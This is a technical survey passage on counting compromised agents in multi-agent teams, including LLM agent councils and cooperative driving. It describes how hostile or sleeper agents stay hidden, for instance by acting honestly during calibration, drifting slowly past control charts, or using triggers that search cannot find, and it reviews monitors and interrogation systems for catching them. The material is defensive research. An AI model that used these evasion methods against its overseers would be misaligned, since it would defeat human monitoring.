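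In the main test of *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), a fifth of the clients started attacking in round 10, and the scoring system identified them within 15 to 20 rounds. A count in the first nine rounds would have found no attackers. Around rounds 40 to 50, some attackers sent honest updates for a while, and their scores partly recovered. The paper relies on a moving average with a weight of 0.9 to slow such recoveries, but this slows them only mildly. A plain moving average that keeps 90% of the old score each round would raise a perfectly behaved client's score from 0.3 to about 0.76 in ten rounds.

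### The same reports with two different counts

Even when compromised agents don't hide, their number can't always be determined from what they send. Suppose ten clients each upload one number, and eight send 0 while two send 5. The attacker may control the two that sent 5, or all ten may be honest and a fifth of honest clients may hold unusual data that produce a 5. The reports are the same in both cases, but f, the number of compromised clients, is 2 in the first and 0 in the second. More clients don't help, since 200 fives among a thousand reports would fit both explanations equally well.

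The correct average also differs, since it is 0 if the fives are attacks and 1 if they are honest. Any aggregator must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) gives the general limit. If ρ² is the expected squared distance between two honest reports, there are cases in which every aggregator has an expected squared error of at least ηρ², however many agents report. The limit applies to counting too, because a defender who could tell from the reports whether f was 0 or 2 would know whether to drop the fives.

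This problem is acute in teams of language models, because honest models vary and make mistakes. Lee and colleagues put faulty honest models and adversarial ones in the same class, partly because the other agents can't tell hallucination from manipulation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* adds that language models' behaviour is neither deterministic nor verifiable, although classical theory assumes that agents' behaviour is both.

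Tracking each agent over time helps if its deviations persist. Suppose an honest client's uploads vary from round to round with standard deviation σ, and a compromised client adds a constant push of σ/2. The noise hides the push in a single round, but averaging a client's uploads over r rounds shrinks the noise to σ/√r and leaves the push unchanged. The push reaches two standard errors after 16 rounds and three after 36. After five rounds it is only 1.1 standard errors, so an early estimate would usually miss it.

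Karimireddy and colleagues build a defence on this principle, in which each client sends a running average of its updates. They also prove that a rule that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds can be left with a permanent error, because small pushes accumulate in the model. The defence works only if the attacker controls the same clients throughout. If the set of Byzantine clients can change each round, every algorithm faces the same lower limit on its error. An honest client with unusual data also deviates in the same direction every time, so persistent deviation doesn't prove an attack.

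### When the team splits evenly

Suppose five agents report 0 and five report 1,000. The reports don't show which group is honest, and any combined answer is at least 500 away from one of the two possible true values. The attacker can make the gap as wide as it wants, so the error has no upper limit. Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem likewise allows an infinite error once more than half of the agents are compromised.

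If ten agents split evenly into an honest camp and a hostile one, f is 5 whichever camp is hostile, but the defender still doesn't know which to trust. If they split six to four, f could be 4 or 6, and the defender has to assume an honest majority to choose between them, as in the spectrum-sensing work.

A trusted reference, such as a question with a known answer, removes the need for that assumption even if it is imperfect. If one check correctly identifies the honest group 90% of the time, the majority of three independent checks does so 97% of the time. With a good enough reference, the defender can recognise the hostile agents even when they make up four out of five. But dormant agents agree with the reference as often as honest ones do.

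### A lower bound on the compromised fraction

A defender often knows from tests before deployment how honest agents behave, but has no examples of the attack. Suppose honest agents answer 90% of a set of questions correctly and the deployed team answers 72% correctly. If a fraction η of the team is compromised and compromised agents answer correctly with probability c, then 0.72 = 0.9(1 − η) + cη, so η = 0.18/(0.9 − c).

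| Compromised models answer correctly (c) | Compromised fraction that fits the data (η) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 45% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 72% | 100% |

The data show only that at least 20% of the team is compromised. Estimating the actual share is what statisticians call mixture-proportion estimation, since the team's reports are a mixture of honest and hostile ones in unknown proportions. In *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) analyse the case where the honest distribution is known and the hostile one isn't. They show that the proportion can't be determined without a further assumption, because hostile agents could always have produced some of the reports that look honest.

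What the data do determine is the smallest proportion that fits. For any test that flags a share x of the team's reports and a share α of honest ones, their bound is

η ≥ (x − α)/(1 − α).

Here the test flags wrong answers, so x = 0.28, α = 0.1 and the bound is 0.2. This bound is the Rogan–Gladen estimate with the miss rate β set to zero. We could replace it with an estimate if we knew the true miss rate, but that depends on how the attacker behaves.

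The extra assumption is that hostile behaviour has no honest behaviour mixed into it. This holds if honest agents send some kind of report that compromised agents never send, such as correct answers in the first row of the table. An attacker can break the assumption by having compromised agents behave honestly part of the time. If they misbehave in a share q of their reports, the smallest fraction that fits the pooled data is at most qη. A team in which 20% of agents always lie therefore produces the same mix of reports as one in which 40% lie half the time. Tracking each agent separately over enough rounds can distinguish these two teams, but it can't reveal compromised agents that never lie.

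Blanchard and colleagues derive a lower confidence limit that holds for any attack. They also prove that no useful upper limit holds for every attack unless the set of possible reports is finite, even under the extra assumption, which their definition of an upper limit includes. A defender can therefore show that some agents are compromised but not that none are. The upper limits calculated earlier from clean samples were valid only because the miss rate was assumed to be known.

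*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) shows that a weaker assumption is enough. The defender has to know what share of one kind of report comes from honest agents. In the example, the team gives correct answers 0.72/0.9 = 0.8 times as often as honest models do. If the defender also knows that honest models sent 75% of the team's correct answers, the honest fraction is 0.75 × 0.8 = 60%, and η is 40%. Knowing only an upper limit on that share can reduce the bias and never increases it. To learn the share, the defender has to inspect the senders, for instance their software or access logs, because correct answers from honest and compromised agents look alike.

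### Does a quiet attacker matter?

If a defence repeats its test every round, counting the agents that are misbehaving now is largely enough, as PRBI's success against intermittent attackers suggests. An attacker who has to behave well to avoid detection does little damage in the meantime.

The argument is stronger if agents can't tell a probe from ordinary work. Suppose a random 10% of rounds are probes. An attacker who misbehaves in 29 rounds then has a 95% chance of being caught at least once, compared with 10% for an attacker who misbehaves in only one. Unpredictable probing therefore deters an attacker who needs many small acts, but not one who needs only a single large act.

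Sun and Wang (2026) make this limit precise in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*. In their model, a central controller assigns each agent an action, and a hidden, fixed group of compromised agents can secretly replace the actions assigned to them. The controller sees the plan and the results, but not the replacements. Sun and Wang separately measure how much the controller loses under the actual attack and how exposed its plans are to the worst possible attack.

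A controller can lose nothing and still be exposed to attack. For example, it may have a choice between plans A and B, which both work perfectly if nobody interferes, while an attacker controls an agent that could ruin one of them. As long as the attacker waits, the controller loses nothing and sees the same results whichever plan is vulnerable. Yet in at least one of the two cases, it chooses the vulnerable plan at least half the time, and more experience doesn't change that. Sun and Wang prove that this exposure can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the actual loss is zero, so no algorithm can certify security from the observed results alone.

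A count of compromised agents based on their current behaviour may therefore be adequate for small, repeated decisions whose harm can be reversed, but it offers very little protection before a decision that an attacker could ruin with a single action.

### Members that join and agents that turn

An estimate can also be right when the defender makes it and wrong soon afterwards, most simply because new agents join. If a full test has shown that f is at most 1, each untested newcomer raises that limit by one, so three new cars at the junction raise it to 4. The defender can restore the old limit by testing only the newcomers, provided that the existing members haven't changed.

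Existing members may also be compromised after the count. Suppose each honest agent has a probability h of being compromised in any round, independently of the others. With m honest agents, the chance that all are still honest after t rounds is (1 − h)^(mt). For 20 honest agents and h = 0.1%, the count has an even chance of being out of date after 35 rounds. To keep that chance below 10%, the defender has to count again every five rounds, or every 21 rounds if there are only five honest agents. If all the agents share one vulnerability, they may be compromised together. The count then stays accurate for longer on average, but the eventual error is much larger.

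*TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents that become hostile partway through a task. Six agents answered a question over four rounds, reading one another's messages from the second round on. Two, three or four of them turned hostile in round 3 or 4 and argued plausibly for a particular wrong answer. A single hostile message cut an honest agent's accuracy by 22% to 61%, depending on the benchmark.

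Fan and colleagues' method, TodyComm, re-rates every agent each round and uses the ratings to decide who may send messages to whom and whose answers count at the end. They compared it with methods whose links don't adapt during the task, including AgentPrune, which removes links during training. The table shows percent accuracy on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, and OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

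| Agents that turned, out of 6 | MMLU, all agents linked | MMLU, AgentPrune | MMLU, TodyComm | OpenBookQA, AgentPrune | OpenBookQA, TodyComm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.9 | 69.3 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 84.8 |
| 3 | 46.6 | 55.3 | 68.9 | 44.2 | 84.2 |
| 4 | 41.4 | 53.4 | 64.7 | 39.2 | 80.5 |

Adapting helped most when at least half the team turned hostile. With two hostile agents, it didn't always help, and TodyComm scored lower than AgentPrune on medical questions (61.0 versus 66.7). Part of TodyComm's advantage comes from the final vote, where the other methods include every agent. TodyComm also learned its ratings from training tasks with known answers, in which agents turned hostile in a similar way.

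The timing in this experiment is the worst case for an early estimate. A perfect count in the first two rounds correctly gives f̂ = 0, but by the final vote that estimate is 33 to 67 percentage points too low. Any schedule that stops before the last round is unsafe, because an agent can turn malicious in that round. If the defender can check only once per task, it should examine the final answers just before combining them.

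### Honest agents that follow the attackers

Compromised agents can also change how honest ones behave. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, studied this in populations of 12 agents, all running the same small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each agent repeatedly chose whether to escalate or dismiss the same ambiguous security alert, each time with a randomly chosen partner. The prompt rewarded agents for matching their partner's choice, and each agent remembered its last five encounters. After 15 rounds with only honest agents, they replaced some of the agents with adversaries that always dismissed the alert.

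In the paper, a population counts as captured when at least 75% of the honest agents' latest choices are dismissals for three rounds in a row. Each row of the table gives results from eight runs in which agents couldn't see one another's reasons. The last column, which isn't from the paper, gives the number of adversaries a defender would infer from the overall dismissal rate, assuming that honest agents still dismiss as often as they did before the attack.

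| Adversaries, out of 12 | Honest agents' mean probability of dismissing | Captures within 20 rounds | Adversaries inferred from dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 1 of 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 2 of 8 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 3 of 8 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 7 of 8 | 8.0 |

The inferred number is too high by a third to a half because the defender mistakes the honest agents' shift for additional adversaries. The shift happens quickly. With six adversaries, honest agents were dismissing with a probability of about 0.70 after five rounds, and the median time to capture was about 12 rounds. A defender counting attackers by their behaviour should therefore do so within the first few rounds after they could have arrived. Later, the defender needs a new baseline for the honest agents.

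The attackers changed the honest agents' behavior only temporarily. When fresh honest agents replaced the six attackers after 5 or 30 rounds, the average probability of dismissing returned to 0.53 in both cases. An agent makes about two decisions per round, so it replaces its five memories in about two and a half rounds. A count taken right after the defender expels the attackers will still reflect some of their influence, and a count taken several rounds later will reflect less.

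A population can relapse without new attackers arriving. In four runs, Magistrali and Shani removed the adversaries after capture, leaving six honest agents. All four populations left the captured state within nine rounds, then re-entered it between rounds 48 and 56 with no adversary present.

Magistrali and Shani also looked for warning signs in the fluctuations before capture. Their best indicator scored 0.595 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, an alarm based on variance preceded only one of 18 captures. Such signs are therefore too unreliable to replace scheduled probing, at least in this setting, where the instructions push agents to conform.

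### Using control charts to decide when to count again

Factories have long used control charts to detect when a process changes. Someone measures the process at regular intervals, calculates the mean and standard deviation over a reference period, and raises an alarm when a new measurement is more than, say, three standard deviations from the mean. If the measurements are normally distributed, this gives a false alarm about once in 370 measurements. A chart takes less work than a full count, so a defender could run one continuously and count again whenever there is an alarm.

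In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tried this on five language-model agents that learned by asking one another questions. Forty of the 50 questions had fixed answers, and the answers to the other ten changed over time. At each step, they compared the agents' responses, reduced the state of the whole team to a single number, and charted it.

The chart raised repeated false alarms when its reference period was fixed at steps 100 to 300, because the agents were legitimately learning. Most of these alarms disappeared when the reference was instead the latest 200 steps. Helm and colleagues then made one agent a sleeper, which behaved normally until step 400 and then gave a planted answer increasingly often, up to 75% of the time. The chart clearly detected this change when it took 10 steps. When it took 800, the reference shifted with the team's behavior,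 and the chart stayed mostly within its limits. The slow attack also did more lasting damage to the honest agents' accuracy.

In 100 simulated runs of each kind, which used a simple rule in place of the language model, an attack that built up over 800 steps caused fewer alarms than one that took 100 steps. At a limit of five standard deviations, the slower attack was almost indistinguishable from no attack.

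Even a sudden shift can be detected only for a limited time. Once half of the moving reference comes from after the change, the shift looks half as large, and after 200 steps it has become part of the baseline. Helm and colleagues prove that the alarm rate then returns to the false-alarm rate. If the chart hasn't raised an alarm within one reference period, the lack of an alarm doesn't show whether a change has occurred. They conjecture that every monitor faces some version of this trade-off between tolerating learning and detecting slow attacks.

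Direct probes with known answers avoid the moving baseline. Halfway through the 800-step attack, the sleeper gave the planted answer 37.5% of the time. Three such questions would have had a 76% chance of exposing it, even while the chart looked normal, if the sleeper couldn't tell them from its teammates' questions. A defender can therefore use alarms to trigger extra counts but should also count at fixed intervals. The chart can't replace the count, because it shows that the team has changed but not how many agents are responsible.

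A late count can overstate the fraction of compromised agents, because honest agents pass on what they hear. In tests by Helm and colleagues, honest models repeated the planted answer about 80% of the time when they found it in memory. Helm and colleagues also simulated 100,000 agents, each in contact with about 1,000 others, and made 100 of them (0.1%) sleepers. By the end, 57% of the other agents had stored the planted answer, so a defender who counted every agent holding it would have greatly overestimated the share the attacker controlled. The chart had raised no more alarms than in runs without sleepers.

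## Probing teams of language-model agents

The simplest way to probe a language-model agent is to ask it a question whose answer the tester already knows. Such questions are easy to write, and their known answers provide the trusted reference that many teams lack. But a wrong answer is only weak evidence of an attack, because honest models also make mistakes, models of the same kind tend to make the same ones, and honest models often accept their teammates' claims.

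### Honest mistakes

Suppose a team has ten agents, all honest, and each gets 20% of questions wrong. The defender asks all ten a single known-answer question. On average two answer wrongly, so a defender who treats every wrong answer as a sign of compromise gets f̂ = 2 and η̂ = 0.2, although both true values are 0.

The correction for test errors removes this bias if the defender knows the 20% error rate, but an estimate from a single question can still be far off by chance. If the agents err independently, four or more will be wrong 12% of the time. The corrected estimate is then at least 2.5 attackers, even assuming that compromised agents always answer wrongly.

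The error rate also depends heavily on the questions. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested teams of GPT-4o-mini agents. With no attacker present, teams that discussed questions as equals got 4% of grade-school mathematics problems wrong, but 42% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. If single agents erred at the same rates, a defender who measured the false-alarm rate on the mathematics problems and then probed with MMLU-Pro would conclude that 40% of an honest team was compromised.

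Asking each agent several questions greatly improves the estimate. Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, studied councils of three language models that discuss a question and then answer it. Members instructed to argue for wrong answers supported the right answer 18% to 24% of the time, compared with 55% to 66% for honest members. The next table is based on rounded rates of 20% and 60% and the assumption that errors are independent across questions. Its last column gives the standard deviation of the corrected estimate for a team of ten with two compromised agents.

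| Questions per agent | Flag an agent with at most this many right | Honest agents flagged (α) | Compromised agents missed (β) | Spread of f̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 20% | 3.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 9% | 26% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3 | 5% | 12% | 1.0 |
| 25 | 9 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0.4 |

With one question per agent, the typical error is larger than the number of attackers. With 25 questions per agent, the estimate is usually right to the nearest whole agent, but a team of ten has to answer 250 questions.

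### Shared mistakes

Agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same questions. In the extreme case, the ten honest agents in the example always give the same answer, so all ten are right on 80% of questions and wrong on the other 20%. The average number of wrong answers per question is still two, but its standard deviation rises from 1.3 to 4. An estimate based on a single question would therefore be that either none or all of the agents are compromised.

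Partly correlated errors also make the estimate less precise. If the errors of any two of n agents have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of wrong answers is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the errors were independent. With ten agents and ρ = 0.3, this factor is 3.7, so the team provides about as much evidence as 2.7 independent agents. The defender can avoid most of this loss by giving each agent a different question of similar difficulty, since one hard question then affects only one agent.

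Using different models reduces the overlap in their errors but doesn't eliminate it. Stan and Napoletano's council had three models from different developers, with accuracies of about 74%, 68% and 68% on yes-or-no claims. If they had erred independently at those rates, about 7% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, but 18% were. Some of the excess may come from the discussion, in which one model can persuade the others to adopt its mistake.

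Shared mistakes do the most harm to methods that have no known answers and judge agents by how well they agree. When most of the team makes the same mistake, an honest agent that answers correctly looks like the attacker. A coordinated attack has the same effect. Stan and Napoletano fitted the Dawid–Skene model without labels to councils in which two of the three members were corrupted, and only 17.8% of its answers were correct. The model had rated the attackers as the reliable members. Sensor networks face the same mirror-image problem.

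### Persuasion

Honest agents can also be argued out of a correct answer, and they then count as compromised. This can happen within a single question, much faster than the conversions described in the previous section. In Stan and Napoletano's councils where two of the three members were attackers, the share of members behaving as if corrupted was 0.68 in one set of tests and 0.72 in another, slightly above the true share of 0.67.

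*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) reports a larger effect. On 50 programming problems, an honest agent using a small Llama model solved 32% before talking to its teammates and 16% afterwards. If a defender measured the first figure in advance and then observed the second, the lower bound from the previous section would be (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, so a set of honest agents would appear at least half compromised.

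Ebrahimi and colleagues found that adversarial agents sometimes switched to the correct answer during a discussion, either because honest agents convinced them or because they had already misled the others and no longer needed to lie. A count based on final answers would also miss these agents.

The remedy is to record each agent's answer before the discussion starts. Stan and Napoletano tested this on councils with two attackers. One version of their method was right 93.3% of the time when it used only the opening answers, compared with 73.6% when it used the whole discussion.

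### Calibrating a council before live use

Stan and Napoletano's method, Bayesian Dialectical Argumentation, scores each model in a council on questions with known answers. Each model proposes an answer, and in two further rounds it can propose again, challenge a teammate's answer or concede. The method ignores the arguments and records only which answer each move supports. About 25 questions with known answers are enough to estimate how often each model supports the right answer.

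In live use, a member whose estimated reliability is μ gets a vote with weight ln[μ/(1 − μ)]. A member that is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, and one that is right 20% of the time gets −1.39, so its vote counts as fairly strong evidence for the opposite answer. On yes-or-no claims with two attackers, a simple majority was right 36.9% of the time and the weighted vote 73.4%. A version that also learns which wrong answers each member favours reached 89.2%. This was higher than the 75.8% it reached with no attackers, because the votes of a member that lies consistently are very informative.

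The method outputs a reliability for every member, which identifies the attackers, and a defender could count them by choosing a cutoff. A cutoff of 50%, where the weight turns negative, is a poor choice for counting. An honest member that is right 55% of the time would score below 50% on 25 questions in about 31% of cases, and would then be counted as an attacker. This error hardly matters for the council's answer, since a weight near zero has little effect either way.

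Calibration relies on attackers misbehaving during it and keeping the same places in the council afterwards. Stan and Napoletano acknowledge that an agent that behaves well during calibration keeps its good score until someone recalibrates. In their tests, recalibration corrected the score even when the agent was hostile in only a fifth of the recalibration tasks.

### Questioning agents about their behaviour

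Some attackers rarely give a plainly wrong answer. They may push for a solution that works but isn't the best, shift the discussion to a slightly different problem, cite invented facts, or waste time with needless checks. Xie and colleagues built AgentXposed to find such agents from their messages alone. It works in three stages:

1. A language model reads each agent's role and early messages and scores it from 1 to 10 on the six traits of HEXACO, a personality model from psychology that includes honesty.
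2. As the team works, the judge updates the scores and compares each agent with its earlier self and with its teammates. If an agent's scores move by more than one point on average, questioning begins.
3. The system asks each agent a series of questions, adapting each one to the previous replies, in a style borrowed from police interrogation. It flags the agents whose scores have moved furthest.

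Xie and colleagues tested it on MMLU discussions with one malicious agent per team. The ranges in the table cover teams organised with a coordinator, in layers, or as equals. The last column, which isn't in their paper, divides the share of attackers caught by the share of flags that were correct. This gives the average number of agents flagged per team, when the true number is one.

| Attacker's tactic | Attackers caught | Flags that were correct | Average f̂ when f = 1 |
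|---|---|---|---|
| Push a worse solution | 74–78% | 81–84% | 0.90–0.93 |
| Invent facts | 66–68% | 77–79% | 0.85–0.86 |
| Shift the problem | 66–70% | 77–79% | 0.85–0.89 |
| Waste time | 56–64% | 75–78% | 0.74–0.81 |

AgentXposed aims to identify attackers rather than count them, but counting its flags would give a better estimate of their number than its detection rates suggest. It misses between a fifth and nearly half of the attackers, yet the average count is only 7% to 26% too low because wrongly flagged honest agents offset some of the misses. With more attackers, they would offset a smaller share. For example, if the rates for time-wasting attacks in a team of equals stayed the same, three attackers would produce fewer than 1.9 flags on average.

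Attackers who made no effort to hide were much easier to find, with up to 95% caught.

A Trojan agent is even harder to detect because it behaves normally until it meets a trigger that its maker planted, such as a particular phrase or turn in a conversation. *The Adaptive Interrogator* (Khan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the Conversational Trojan Unmasking System, which searches for such triggers. A judge agent talks to the team, and an evolutionary algorithm refines its probes over successive rounds to provoke Trojan agents into revealing themselves.

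Khan and colleagues report detection rates of up to 100% in some configurations and negligible false positives on teams without a Trojan. The method identifies particular compromised agents, so a defender could count them, but the count would only be a lower limit. Evolutionary search generally needs partial successes to build on, so it has no way to approach an arbitrary password trigger if near matches have no effect. An audit that finds no Trojan therefore rules out only the kinds of trigger that the search is good at finding.

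### Learning credibility during normal work

A team that answers many questions can learn whom to trust as it goes. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' system, each agent has a credibility score that starts at a default such as 0.5. After every question, a judge rates the team's answer with a reward r between −1 and 1 and estimates each agent's contribution k to that answer. The score c then changes to

c(1 + λkr),

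where λ is the learning rate. A coordinator sees the scores when it combines the next set of answers.

When the team gets a question wrong, the agents that contributed most to the answer lose the most credibility. An honest agent that the others ignored loses almost nothing, so the method can work even when most of the team is hostile. If agents answer without talking to each other, the system can calculate contributions as Shapley values, which measure how much an agent changes the reward, averaged over all the groups it could join. Otherwise a language-model judge, GPT-4o mini in the experiments, reads the discussion and scores each agent's contribution.

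The scores separate faster when the judge concentrates blame on fewer agents. Suppose λ = 0.1 and every answer is completely wrong. If the judge always puts all the blame on one agent, that agent's score halves in seven questions. If an agent gets a fifth of the blame each time, its score takes 35 questions to halve. If all five agents get that share, their scores fall together and don't show which agents to trust. Ebrahimi and colleagues plot the scores of hostile and honest agents diverging but don't state a typical number of questions. After only a few questions, the scores would probably still be close to their starting values.

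Ebrahimi and colleagues also varied the number of adversaries in a team of five from one to four (20% to 80%). On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics, accuracy with credibility scores stayed within about two points of 31% regardless of the number of adversaries. Methods without the scores never exceeded 24%. The stability is impressive, but the accuracy is low, since guessing among four options gives 25%.

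The flat result also means a defender can't infer the number of attackers from the team's accuracy. Other results support this. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models*, compared team designs under the same kind of prompt attack. Accuracy fell by 6.5% to 12.7% in teams with fixed communication links, but by less than 5% in teams that chose their links to suit the task. In Xie and colleagues' tests, a single attacker reduced accuracy on programming problems to 56% in a team of three and to 31% in a team of six, even though it made up half as large a share of the bigger team.

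The credibility scores don't provide a count either. They rank the agents, and a cutoff would single out the lowest-ranked ones as compromised, but weak honest agents also rank near the bottom. The results also depend on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a small Llama model, accuracy in their best mathematics setting fell by 54%. They concede that if a judge is strong enough to do the job well, it may be simpler to have it answer the questions itself.

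### SecMAS: choosing the answer with the most support

SecMAS, which Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) propose in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, adapts a rule from federated learning to choose one answer from a group of n agents without trying to identify the attackers. The rule takes as given an upper limit f̂ on the number of malicious agents. An embedding model converts each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings have a cosine similarity close to 1. SecMAS scores each answer by its total similarity to the n − f̂ − 2 answers most like it (six answers when n = 10 and f̂ = 2) and selects the answer with the highest score.

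Wang and colleagues prove that if every honest answer has a similarity above 1 − ε to the correct one, the selected answer has a similarity above 1 − C²ε, where

C = 1 + 2√[(n − f̂ − 2)/(n − 2f̂ − 1)].

This holds even if the selected answer comes from an attacker, because such an answer can only be selected if it is close to honest answers. A companion theorem limits how close the selected answer can be to one the attacker chose in advance. Both theorems require f̂ to be at least the true number f, and the formula requires n to exceed 2f̂ + 1, so f̂ can be at most 4 for ten agents.

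| f̂, for ten agents | C² | Guaranteed similarity if ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 0.50 |

An ε of 0.02 is optimistic. In Wang and colleagues' tests without attackers, the average similarity between the final answers and the reference answers was only 0.80 to 0.84. If individual agents' answers are about equally close, ε is at least 0.16, and the guaranteed similarity for f̂ = 2 is −0.6, which is practically no guarantee.

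The experiments are much more encouraging than the theorem. With two malicious agents in a group of ten, the strongest attack succeeded up to 100% of the time against other ways of combining answers, and at most 2% of the time against SecMAS. With the number of malicious agents still at two, SecMAS became vulnerable when f̂ was set to 1 but resisted attack at 2, 3 and 4, with almost no loss of quality when there was no attack. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest f̂ = n/2 − 1 when the true number of malicious agents is unknown.

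Those tests involved almost no honest error, however. Without attackers, the judge found no wrong final answers, and one of the models that the agents used had written the tasks and the reference answers. The theorem holds only if every honest answer is good, and if eight honest agents each err independently 20% of the time, all eight are right in only 17% of cases. Counting honest mistakes as malicious gives a more realistic guarantee. With two attackers and f̂ = 4, the total number of attackers and mistaken agents then stays within the limit 80% of the time. If the honest agents share a model, they are more likely to err together and exceed the limit, and SecMAS may select their shared mistake because it has the most support.

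### What a direct estimate would require

None of these methods estimates the compromised fraction itself. The driving methods do, but several of their assumptions fail for language models.

The most important assumption is that one compromised member contaminates a whole group. This is roughly true when a car averages feature maps, but a majority vote can hide a compromised member. Suppose five agents vote on a yes-or-no question, honest agents err independently 20% of the time, and compromised agents always vote for the wrong answer.

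| Compromised, out of 5 | Chance that the group's answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 or more | 100% |

As a group probe, the vote has a false-alarm rate of 6% and misses a single attacker 82% of the time. Group-testing formulas treat one attacker in a group the same as three, so they would badly underestimate small numbers of attackers. An estimator for voting teams would instead need a table like this one, with error rates measured for the models those teams use.

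Pooling also doesn't reduce the number of calls for language-model agents. A car can test five teammates with one detection run, but five language models need at least five calls to produce a group answer. Since the defender can usually read each answer separately, testing the agents individually reveals more with the same number of calls.

To apply the driving methods to language models, the defender would have to replace the ego car's own view with known answers or a trusted model. The driving methods also assume that honest agents rarely fail a test and that testing doesn't change them. For language models, the defender would need to measure how often honest agents fail, using the same models and the same kind of question. The defender would also need to question each agent privately, before any discussion, and keep the exchange out of any memory that other agents can read.

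## What a wrong estimate does to defences that select teammates

A wrong η̂ affects ROBOSAC only by changing how many teammates the ego car draws at once. With five teammates, seven draws per frame and η̂ = 0.2, ROBOSAC's formula gives groups of three, whatever the true number of attackers.

If one teammate is hostile, four of the ten possible trios are clean, so the car has a 97% chance (1 − 0.6⁷) of finding a clean one within seven draws. If two are hostile, only one trio is clean and the chance falls to 52% (1 − 0.9⁷). If three are hostile, no trio is clean, so every draw fails.

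If all seven draws fail, the car relies on its own sensors alone. An underestimate therefore makes the car see less, but it never makes the car accept an attacker as a teammate, as long as the check catches every attack.

### What lost draws and lost teammates cost

Li and colleagues measured detection with one attacker, groups of three and different limits on the number of draws. Average precision was 63.5 for the ego car alone and 78.0 when it always had three honest teammates. The last column of the table assumes that each frame with a group of three honest teammates scores 78.0 and every other frame scores 63.5.

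| Draws allowed per frame | Frames with a clean trio, measured | Same, calculated | Average precision, measured | Average precision, from the measured share of clean trios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 40% | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 77% | 78% | 74.8 | 74.7 |
| 5 | 96% | 92% | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| 7 | 100% | 97% | 77.3 | 78.0 |

The simple average is within a point of every measurement, so it should also give a fair idea of what a wrong estimate costs.

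Li and colleagues don't report a score for a single honest teammate, but their other scores give a range for it. Three honest teammates add 14.5 points to the ego car's score, and two more add only 3.3. If each extra teammate adds no more than the one before, the first adds between 4.8 and 11.2 points. The next table uses that range, with seven draws per frame and an error-free check. The formula breaks down at η̂ = 0, so the values there are calculated as if the car tries all five teammates together.

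| Compromised, out of 5 | η̂ = 0 (group of 5) | η̂ = 0.2 (group of 3) | η̂ = 0.4 (group of 1) | η̂ = 0.6 or more (no teammates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3 | 78.0 | 68–75 | 63.5 |
| 1 | 63.5 | 77.6 | 68–75 | 63.5 |
| 2 | 63.5 | 71.1 | 68–75 | 63.5 |
| 3 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 68–74 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 67–72 | 63.5 |

Even with a perfect check, overestimating the number of attackers can do less harm than underestimating it. With one attacker, overestimating by one cuts the group from three teammates to one and loses 3 to 9 points. Underestimating by one loses 14 points, because the car keeps trying a group of five that always includes the attacker.

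With two attackers, the car may do as well with the wrong estimate of 0.2 as with the correct one of 0.4. The formula requires a 99% chance of finding a clean group, and with the correct estimate the car has to drop from three teammates to one to reach it. With pairs, the car would find a clean group in 92% of frames and score between 72 and 75. That beats trios, and it also beats single teammates if each extra teammate adds less than the one before. But with seven draws and a 99% target, no possible value of η̂ for a team of five makes the formula select pairs.

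An underestimate also adds computing time. With groups of three, the car makes 2.4 draws per frame on average if one teammate is hostile, 5.2 if two are, and all seven if three or more are. Each draw takes 27 milliseconds and the ego car's own detection takes 17, so a frame with seven draws takes 206 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 200 between frames.

These effects recur in every frame if the teammates keep changing. In a stable team, the car can continue its search in the next frame and keep the first clean group it finds. With two attackers and groups of three, it finds the clean trio within three frames 89% of the time, so the underestimate soon stops mattering. With three attackers it never finds a clean trio, but repeated failures suggest that the estimate is too low, because two frames in a row would fail less than once in a thousand times if only one teammate were hostile.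 An overestimate produces no such warning, because the car nearly always finds one honest teammate and has no reason to try a larger group.

### When the check misses attackers

Suppose now that the check has a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β of 5% each. A false-alarm rate near 5% is realistic because *Malicious Agent Detection for Robust Multi-Agent Collaborative Perception* (2023) reports a rate close to 5% for its detector on the V2X-Sim data. The miss rate is harder to control because it depends on the attack.

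If a share c of the possible groups is clean and the car draws until it accepts one, the accepted group is contaminated with probability

(1 − c)β / [(1 − c)β + c(1 − α)].

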